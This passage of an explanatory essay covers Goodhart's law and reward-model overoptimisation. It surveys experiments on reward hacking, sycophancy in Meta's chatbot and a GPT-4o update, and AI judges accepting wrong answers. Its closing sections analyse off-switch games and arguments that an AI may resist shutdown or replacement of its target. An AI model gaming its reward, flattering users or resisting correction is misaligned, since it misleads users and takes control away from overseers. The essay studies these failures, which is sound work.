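Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models for heavy-tailed errors: an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, and Starling 7B-alpha. They could measure only the distribution of U, since nobody has a record of V. They argue that a light-tailed U strongly suggests light-tailed errors, because a heavy tail in X would normally show in U.

They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's rewards looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier and a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but they were still consistent with a light-tailed distribution. They then had another language model, Llama 7B-chat, write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, which are more like what a reward model scores in training. Starling's rewards for these texts were roughly normal.

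Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the team also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method developed for attacking language models. The best sequence it found had a reward of only 2.24 and was extremely improbable under Llama. A model that produced this sequence 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL of 13.35 nats and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Keeping only the best of about every 630,000 ordinary outputs would gain far more for the same KL. The search did not find the enormous rewards at small KL that appear in the power-law example.

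This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but both are small by current standards, the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and later reward models may have heavier tails. If errors are light-tailed and independent of value, heavy optimisation should not make outputs worse, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already observed it doing so in experiments with small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of value.

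### When more selection makes the result worse

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also treats the measure as the sum of the goal and an error, but examines the correlation between U and V among the options that pass the threshold. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further selection is useless, from a strong one, under which further selection does harm.

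When V and X are both normal, the correlation between U and V among the top options approaches zero extremely slowly. This happens because the top options all have nearly the same U, so the small differences in U are weak evidence of which option is best. But the straight line from the normal case still holds, so a higher threshold still raises the average V. When V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average V rises to a plateau, as in the middle column of the table.

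When V has the same range and the error follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative. This happens because a power-law error that exceeds a high bar tends to exceed it by a wide margin, which grows with the bar. With the power law from the table and a threshold of 11, good options need an error above 10, and those that pass have an average error of 20 and so an average U of 21. Bad options need an error above 12, and those that pass have an average error of 24 and an average U of 23, so the bad options that pass score higher on average than the good ones.

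El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors follow a power law. If the correlation between U and V over all options is 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half. With a correlation of 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal and the correlation is 0.99, their formula allows selection down to about one option in 50 billion.

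These limits apply only when V has a maximum. If V also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error, harm begins only at much stronger selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it appears only at about the top one in four million, whereas the limit for a bounded V would be about one in 256. If V has the thicker tail, the correlation among the top options approaches 1. "Harm" here means a worse result than weaker selection would give. Because the error is independent of V, even the strongest selection does no worse on average than a random pick.

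Their computer calculations for log-normal errors gave an odder pattern, in which the average V rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. They warn that the numbers may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it must end. A log-normal error and a bounded V meet the conditions of Thomas and Kwa's theorem, so the average V eventually returns to where it began.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers know a user's fixed underlying taste but underestimate how much consuming content pulls the user's stated preferences towards that content. The designers test 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differ in how far they adjust after each response, and deploy the one with the highest predicted satisfaction. Predicted and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The deployed version had a predicted score of 61,099 but a true score of 986, while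 the best version available had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows how one wrong assumption can produce a few enormous errors in a measure that is otherwise quite good.

### Errors that depend on value

Independence between value and error is the weakest assumption in these results, as everyone involved admits. Thomas and Kwa expect ambitious plans to matter more, for good or ill, and to be harder to evaluate, so extreme values and large errors would occur together. Yudkowsky's ten options also violated independence, because the worst ones had the largest errors.

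An evaluator can be unbiased for every kind of option and still lead to bad choices. Suppose V is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The evaluator makes no error when V is +1, but when V is −1 its error is +10 or −10 with equal probability. The average error is zero for both good and bad options. But a good option always has a U of 1, while half of the bad ones have a U of 9, so every option with the highest possible score is bad. An AI that picks the highest U from ten options gets a bad one about 94 per cent of the time, and the average V of its choice is −0.89, compared with 0 for a random pick. The errors are never larger than 10, so light tails do not prevent this failure.

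*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows how to construct, for any V with a finite mean and no lower limit, an unbiased error that makes strong selection worse than random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved a more extreme result. In their construction, the error has an average of zero and the same variance for every value of V. Only the shape of its tail differs, and it is slightly thicker for worse options. As selection gets stronger, the average V of the selected options falls without limit. Checking that a measure is unbiased and equally precise for good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

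The favourable theorem can fail if the error is only required to be unbiased and light-tailed for each value of V separately, as a counterexample in the comments on Thomas and Kwa's post shows. In the counterexample, V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. When V is between −1 and 1, the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and for all other V there is no error. An option can then reach a very high U with either a very high V and no error or an ordinary V and a large error. The second is far more likely because the error has the wider bell curve, so nearly all the options with the highest U have a V between −1 and 1.

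The comment's guess is that their average V approaches 0, and Kwa and colleagues repeat that figure, but direct calculation gives a limit of 1. Within the range from −1 to 1, options with a higher V need a smaller error to pass the threshold, so as the threshold rises, the options that pass are increasingly those with V close to 1. Their average V is about 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.96 at a threshold of 100. The example still shows that removing the errors for the best options makes the result worse, because those options no longer receive the overestimates that would have put them above the threshold. If the error had the same wide bell curve for every V, the average V would be about 2 at a threshold of 10 and 20 at a threshold of 100, and would keep growing.

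Thomas and Kwa mention the hope that very good plans may sometimes be easier to evaluate, for example when a plan comes with a formal proof that a computer can check. Easier evaluation helps an AI that knows which of its estimates are reliable and shrinks the others, but it may make an AI that simply takes the highest score do worse.

In a review posted under Thomas and Kwa's article, the reviewer questions whether a proxy's error should be modelled as random noise. People choose a proxy because it works in familiar conditions, but elsewhere, as with the smiles, it may have no relation to the goal, or a negative one. For example, an expert's opinion of a research proposal is normally a good guide to its quality, but not if the proposal contains skilful psychological manipulation. The reviewer does not expect such an effect "to behave like independent random noise at all".

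Thomas and Kwa had largely conceded this. One of them told the reader who disliked the word "catastrophic" that they had set out to study regressional Goodhart error, for which independence is a natural assumption. He considered the extremal kind more important overall, but other researchers had already modelled it. It interested them that selection could fail even when error had nothing to do with value. They also gave a rough defence of independence as a starting point, on the grounds that some features of a plan, such as an optimistic tone, may raise its rating without making it much better or worse.

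That defence is reasonable for tone but much weaker for manipulation, since a plan that manipulates its reader probably differs from an honest plan in other ways too. Once error and value are related, the result depends not only on the tails but also on how good or bad the most overrated options are. For a learned U, the direct way to find out is to train a reward model, optimise against it and examine the highest-scoring options.

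## What experiments with learned reward models show

A reward model's score is the closest thing in current practice to the theory's U. Researchers can deliberately raise the score and see what happens to V, if they can measure V.

### Training a reward model and optimising against it

Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They give it a prompt, collect two responses and ask a person which is better. After thousands of such comparisons, they train a second network to give each response a single number, U. They usually assume that the chance of a person preferring response a to response b is

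1 / (1 + e^(U(b) − U(a)))

and adjust the network until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible under this formula. Equal scores mean a chance of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 points means about 88 per cent.

The simplest way to use a learned reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the developers keep the one with the highest U. This is an arg max over n options and leaves the language model unchanged. The KL divergence between the chosen responses and ordinary ones is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for the better of two and 5.9 nats for the best of a thousand.

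Each step of reinforcement learning makes the language model slightly more likely to produce high-scoring responses. After thousands of steps, the model can be very different from the original.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. The smaller models' scores were U, and the gold model's score stood in for V. They then optimised a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model.

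As optimisation got stronger, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while U kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fit the gold score's gain:

best of n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how soon the improvement stops. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the chosen responses are no better than ordinary ones. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more gently. The team found both formulas by trial and error, but they chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

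One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table gives some of the answers that a reward model with 12 million parameters chose.

| Answers to choose from | Winning answer | U | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
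| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

For one question, a search over ten answers found the right one, but a wider search selected a wrong answer involving a tornado instead. The gold score for a single question varies erratically as the search widens, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many questions.

Independent errors that follow a bell curve cannot explain the fall, because selecting on scores with such errors always raises V on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart error. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length well after extra words have stopped helping. The researchers attribute the slower growth of the gold score before the peak to regressional error. This division is their interpretation of the two coefficients, and they did not test it separately.

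### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked higher. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

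They also compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses these results alongside a later study, in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one. The models in that study learned directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. Greater size does not seem to eliminate the problem, however. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model still exploited its reward 11.9 per cent of the time under the best conditions tested.

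Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer systems, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy. This peak score grew roughly in proportion to √(ln M). If the proportion were exact, raising M from 600 to 300,000 would increase the peak by only about 40 per cent.

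Aouad and colleagues explain this with the same arithmetic as the optimiser's curse. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve lies no more than about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. Their theorem treats the value of each response as independent of the others, whereas a real reward model learns something about responses it has never seen. The measured curve still has the predicted shape, although a plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxy. They conclude that the KL limit that developers set should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of preference data.

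Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and replace the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated from their formula that k rounds of this would add β × d × ln k to the gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the idea, again with a gold model. Overoptimisation shrank over successive rounds, but the improvement levelled off after about three, and some overoptimisation remained.

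### Gold models, people and the width of the search

A gold model's scores can differ from V. In the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole, a wrong answer, above the sponge, the right one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. The gold model and the proxies were also built alike, and any error they share doesn't show up in the gold score. V could therefore have fallen further than the gold score did.

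Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used people instead. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and asked how much the average human rating rises as selection shifts towards items with a high proxy score. For weak selection they derived

gain ≈ A × √KL + B × KL

where A measures how well the proxy agrees with the human ratings, and a negative B means that the gain is starting to level off. The form is the same as that of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. It predicted the gain on items held back for testing better than A alone did. But the strongest selection in these tests had a KL of 0.10 nats, which is weaker than picking the better of two responses, and Choi and colleagues make no forecast beyond that range.

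Ratings by people therefore cover very gentle optimisation, while the evidence about strong optimisation comes mostly from gold models. Picking the best of 60,000 short answers is a wide search by the standards of this research, but a tiny one beside that of Yudkowsky's smile maximiser, which considers every possible arrangement of matter. Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n sampling, but it moves in small steps from a model that already writes sensible text. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart error, and that their curves may not hold for models that are capable of it. The experiments confirm that optimising a learned U can lower a better measure of value, but they cannot show how bad the result of a vastly wider search would be.

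### How often the fall occurs, and when to stop

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked beyond language models in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids, trees and cliff edges, in which they could calculate everything exactly. In each world they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 data points. That figure depends on the mixture of proxies, since a proxy close to the true reward is less likely to produce a fall.

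They explain this geometrically, describing a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by how often it takes each action in each state. Every possible policy is a point in a many-sided solid, and every reward is a direction in which the policy can improve. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both. Once the policy reaches a face of the solid, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

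A simplified example is a cleaning robot with three hours to work. A unit of real cleaning takes two hours, and a unit of tidying for show takes one. The proxy counts both equally, but the owner cares only about the cleaning. The robot starts by increasing both at the same rate, until one unit of each fills the three hours. The proxy is then 2 and the true value is 1. The robot can raise the proxy further only by replacing cleaning with tidying, so it ends with three units of tidying, a proxy of 3 and a true value of 0.

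Karwowski and colleagues turned this picture into a rule for when to stop optimising. If the developers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's length. For the robot, θ is 45 degrees and the proxy's length is √2, so the threshold is 1. The gain is about 1.41 per unit of distance before the wall and 0.45 along it, so the robot stops at the wall.

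The rule prevented the fall in every simulated case, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. It loses this much because it guards against a fall for every possible true reward within the angle θ. If the robot's owner had valued tidying as much as cleaning, stopping at the wall would have lost a third of the achievable value.

The rule also requires knowing the angle θ. The researchers could calculate it in their simulations because they had created the true reward themselves. For a real system, they suggest estimating it from expert judgement or from the amount of training data. If the estimate is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorem does not refute this, because developers must still know how wrong the proxy might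 be.

### AI judges

Many developers now use a strong language model as the judge, often with a rubric (a written list of what a good answer should contain). *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. The bias includes higher scores for long, flattering or self-assured answers. The error X in the earlier theorems is then the sum of the bias and the noise, and training keeps increasing the bias term.

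Benchmark scores rise and then fall here too. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions reached its best score on a separate benchmark, 31.2 per cent, at around step 240. That score then averaged 28.2 per cent over steps 400 to 600, while the judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On science questions, the benchmark score fell by 22 points from its peak. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) found that models trained on first-draft rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Refining the rubrics by comparing excellent and varied answers delayed the decline until late in training. This fits the theory, because the result of strong selection depends on how accurate U is among the options it scores highest.

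Those benchmarks are also imperfect measures. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) avoided this problem by using school mathematics questions with known answers. A small language model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct ones, and learned from its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's scores did not inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

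The wrong answers also got past other judges, and adding judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. A panel of three models from different developers, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, passed 44 per cent of the wrong answers before training and 55 per cent after.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows. First, Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without written reasoning. This left room for a large gap between acceptance and accuracy, because the gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model reasoned step by step and got 84 per cent right, the gap was under 9 points. Second, accuracy stayed flat, so the training was useless but not measurably harmful to accuracy.

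Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. It then accepted about 1 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 per cent when it was only told to rework the problem. This remedy depends on the judge being able to work out the correct answer itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar effect in a judge of computer code. Several rounds of clearer instructions had failed to raise its agreement with experts, but making it write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement by 9.3 percentage points, to 52 per cent.

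### Predicted approval in products

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on users of Meta's chatbot. About one message in a thousand received a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. The team trained a reward model to predict these reactions and added its score, with varying weight, to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

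The version with the most weight on predicted love received 28 per cent more Love Reactions than the version with none, but its helpfulness score, from a separate reward model trained on experts' preferences, fell by 16 per cent. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and in some conversations every response included it. Users often leave a Love Reaction when they finish a chat, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one.

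This failure differs from the one in the gold-model experiments because the reward model predicted reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real reaction rate, and reactions did rise when Han and colleagues optimised for them. The mistake was to treat a heart reaction as a measure of a good conversation. The search was also limited, since each training step chose the best of only four responses.

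A more famous case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

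*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fuller account of the update, which included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The account includes no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it supports calling user approval one of several causes but doesn't show that it was the main one.

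Users' approval had a clearer role in the decision to release the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, users also came back to this version more often, and the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

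## Why a predicted value is a proxy value

In all these experiments, the score itself was the goal. An obvious improvement is an AI that treats its score U only as an estimate of what people value, and revises it whenever it learns more. Yudkowsky agrees on Arbital that anyone would want to build this. But engineers would still have to define what U estimates, and he expects optimisation to magnify any error in that definition.

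### What learning corrects

Engineers cannot give an AI the function V, because nobody can write it down. They can give it a rule for what counts as evidence about value and how to interpret that evidence. One such rule is to predict how a panel of people would rate an outcome after reading a description of it. Yudkowsky uses T, the formal target, for the quantity that the rule defines as correct. U moves towards T as the AI gathers evidence, so the AI's total error has two parts:

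U − V = (U − T) + (T − V)

The first part is the AI's ignorance of its target, which shrinks as it collects more ratings. The second part is the engineers' mistake in choosing the target. In the panel example, this mistake includes whatever the description omits and every way a description can mislead its readers. Another million ratings would not reduce it, because the AI would only learn more about what the panel would say. Meta's reward model for Love Reactions is a real example, because its U was close to T but T was a poor measure of V.

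Learning therefore removes one part of Goodhart's curse. While U is a rough estimate, a search for high U tends to find options whose T the AI has overestimated. Even when U predicts T perfectly, U is still a proxy for V, and the same search finds options for which T is higher than V.

A very capable AI might well work out that the engineers meant something other than T. Knowing this would change its choices only if the rule made the engineers' intentions part of the target.

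### The brain scan

In Yudkowsky's example, engineers give an AI a definition of human values, T, that refers to human brains. The young AI knows little about brains, but it knows that they produce behaviour, so it treats what people do and say as evidence about T. When they warn it that killing the housecat is bad, it believes them.

Later, a more advanced AI scans a brain with molecular nanotechnology and works out T directly. By the engineers' definition, T is highest when people receive heroin, because that is what brains want most. The AI starts giving people heroin and continues when they shout "stop!", because it already knows everything about the brain that T depends on and the shouting gives it no new information.

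This can happen even when the AI applies Bayes' rule correctly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the heroin plan is worth either 100 or −100 by T, and the young AI considers these equally likely. It expects people to object 90 per cent of the time if the plan is bad by T, and 20 per cent of the time if it is good. When they object, the chance that the plan is bad rises to 82 per cent and the plan's expected worth falls from 0 to −64, so the AI drops it. After the scan, the AI is 99.99 per cent sure that the plan is good. The same objection lowers this only to 99.96 per cent, and the expected worth stays close to 100.

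T was wrong from the start. At first the error did no harm, because the AI was still unsure about the options it affected and cautiously avoided them. Learning removed that uncertainty and the caution with it, so the engineers could have inferred little about the later stage from good behaviour in the early one. Nobody would seriously propose this definition of human values, but the example requires only that T assigns too high a value to some option within the AI's reach, and that the AI can learn T by some route other than people's objections.

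Yudkowsky objects to the idea of choosing a T that the AI can never fully learn. He argues that if nothing is evidence about T, then people shouting "stop!" isn't either, and the AI has no reason to listen. If shouting is evidence about T, the AI can study human behaviour until it has little left to learn.

### Assistance games and the off switch

Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley have tried to use an AI's uncertainty to make it safer. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very simple case. A robot has a plan but does not know how much it is worth to a person. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the plan and wait for the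 person to either allow it or switch the robot off. A rational person allows the plan if it is worth at least 0.

Under these assumptions the robot never loses by waiting, since the person blocks the bad plans and lets the good ones through. A robot that would otherwise have acted gains, on average,

chance that the plan is bad × average harm if it is bad

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the hotel's worth to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice agrees 60 per cent of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. The gain of 8 comes from a 40 per cent chance of avoiding an average harm of 20.

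Neth then drops the assumption that Alice's answer always reveals what she wants. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. If there is a small chance that she gives the wrong answer, asking has a downside, because Rob will sometimes cancel a hotel she would have liked. The table extends Neth's calculation to more cases. The last column gives the rate of misleading answers above which Rob would do better, by its own estimate, to book without asking.

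| Possible worth of the hotel | Book at once | Ask first, if Alice's answer is reliable | Rate of misleading answers that makes asking worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | any |

Rob can stop deferring to Alice while it is still uncertain about what she wants. In the third row, Rob still sees one chance in a hundred that Alice would dislike the hotel, but it books without asking if it expects more than about one misleading answer in 10,000. An agent that maximises expected utility can't expect to lose from free information, so Rob would have no reason to refuse Alice's answer if it could then ignore it. But deferring also means giving up the decision. Neth adds that even the value of free information depends on the agent being certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and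 exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had seen part of this problem. They proved that a robot that is certain of the plan's worth will defer only to a perfectly rational person. They thought it was sometimes right not to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Engineers also can't just make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be unable to tell which plans were worth proposing.

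Later versions of the game relax other assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the AI to leave its switch alone. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person doesn't know everything the AI knows, so the best strategy for the pair sometimes has the AI avoid shutdown even though the person is perfectly rational. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information can make the AI defer less.

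### Fully updated deference

In the original game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only by waiting to see whether she presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this possibility into a general objection.

Suppose an AI has narrowed human values down to two candidates, each with a probability of one half, and no plan scores well on both. A compromise plan would score 40 whichever candidate is correct. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue the correct one themselves and score 60. Of these two options, the AI prefers to shut down. But it can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which candidate is correct, and then optimise that one for a score of 100. An AI that expects to learn more later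 therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now. It would also resist engineers who wanted to replace its T with a better one, because the replacement would usually lead to worse results as measured by the existing T.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this argument as MIRI's attempt to convince CHAI that its approach will not work. In the essay's example, an AI programmed to optimise people's preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour, but is not quite sure what that colour is. People can teach the AI their favourite colour, but learning it would not make the AI give up the paperclips.

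Defenders of assistance games reply that an AI which resists shutdown after learning enough may be right to do so. If V is among the candidates it considers (an assumption called realizability) and it weighs the evidence properly, it will learn what people want. If it can also achieve more of what they want than they can, shutting it down would be bad by their own standards. An AI that resists wrongly must have excluded V from the beginning or misread the evidence, and engineers should fix that fault. Yudkowsky agrees that if engineers could write a rule whose T reliably came out close to V, they could let the AI improve itself at any speed. As of 2017, however, he knew of no formal proposal for such a rule that had survived criticism.

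Both sides therefore agree that the result depends on the gap between T and V. Uncertainty does not protect against a badly chosen T, although the risk of choosing T badly is a main reason for wanting an off switch. Uncertainty can still make an AI safer while it has little evidence, and defenders can reasonably hope that this period will last long enough for researchers to improve T. Neth makes a similar point about the AI's starting beliefs. The off-switch game was supposed to save engineers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. But once answers can mislead, Rob's behaviour depends on its prior over those preferences, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to specify.

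### Why nobody can simply check T against V

Engineers can't compare T directly with V before they let an AI optimise T, because they have no separate record of V. Their evidence about people's values comes from choices, ratings, words and brains, and T is itself a rule for interpreting that evidence. They can check T against their own judgement in cases they understand, as the engineers in the smile example did, but a strong search goes far beyond those cases.

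No amount of data about human behaviour would single out the right interpretation, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Even if the AI knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, for any R, some planner fits the behaviour.

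They illustrate the problem with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and only four tens would beat it. Bob is unlikely to have four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice decides to call. The first two readings in the table are theirs, and the others apply their general constructions to the same hand.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win money | She works out the odds and picks the better option |
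| To flatter Bob by letting him win | She trusts his confidence and picks the better option |
| To lose money | She works out the odds and always picks the worse option for her aim |
| Nothing | She calls in this situation whatever she wants |
| To call, for its own sake | She does whatever is immediately rewarding |

Under the first reading, an AI trying to help Alice should help her win. Under the second and third, it should help her lose. Under the fourth, nothing it does matters to her, and under the fifth, it should arrange for her to keep calling.

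Watching more hands would rule out some readings. If Alice folds when she can see that Bob has four tens, she is probably not trying to let him win. But no number of hands can rule out the third reading, because someone who wants to lose and always chooses the worst way to lose plays exactly like someone who wants to win and always chooses the best way to win. More hands also can't rule out the last two readings if we extend them to cover everything Alice does.

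Scientists usually choose the simplest of several explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. A program that already contains Alice's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to add "and she wants nothing" or "and she wants to do exactly this". Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short addition, so we cannot distinguish what people want from its exact opposite by choosing the simplest explanation. The explanation that most people would accept needs much more information, because it must record which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, it must record that an irrelevant number can have a larger effect on what people will pay for chocolate than on what they will pay for wine.

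Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible reading is more complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments. Measured complexity also depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible reading is very short. But the reversed reward is a serious problem even if the conjecture is false.

Looking inside Alice's head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if she will probably win. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if she will probably lose. Anyone who reads the code can tell which Alice wants money, provided that names such as "probability of winning" mean what they appear to mean. A brain has no such labels, so an AI that scans one still needs a rule for deciding which activity is a desire, which is a belief and which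 is a mistake. In Yudkowsky's example, the engineers got that rule wrong.

An AI that acts on people can also create misleading evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show manipulative advertisements and then conclude from the sales that people really like the products. They argue more generally that an AI with even a slight belief that manipulated preferences count as real may gain by replacing people's preferences with ones that are easier to satisfy.

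An AI may still be able to learn human values. People interpret one another's wishes, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that observation alone does not supply them. Engineers could build such assumptions into an AI, or tell it to rely on human judgements about who is being irrational. But those judgements vary between cultures, and people's views of their own values can depend on the order in which they are asked questions. A mistake in the assumptions becomes part of the gap between T and V, and more data about behaviour will not reveal it.

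### If people have no true values

The argument so far has assumed that people have a V, from which T can differ. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, thinks this assumption is false. Human beings are physical systems that behave like agents only roughly and only in some conditions. Anyone inferring a person's values must decide which atoms belong to the person, what to do when the person wants different things at different times, and how to extend those wants to situations that nobody has faced. No set of choices is uniquely correct, and different choices lead to different values. On this view, V depends on interpretation, as T does, and the difference between them has no definite size.

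Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes this view more plausible. If complete knowledge of someone's behaviour fits many sets of values, perhaps no further fact makes one of them the true set. Steiner also objects on practical grounds that no AI can match a V that does not exist, so anyone who uses Goodhart's law to judge designs will reject good designs along with bad ones.

Assuming a V does not necessarily favour the optimist. Without a single V there may be many acceptable targets, and an AI might avoid everything that people clearly reject without finding one correct answer. Steiner hopes for something like this. So even if optimisation goes wrong when there is a fact about what people value, it might go better when there is none.

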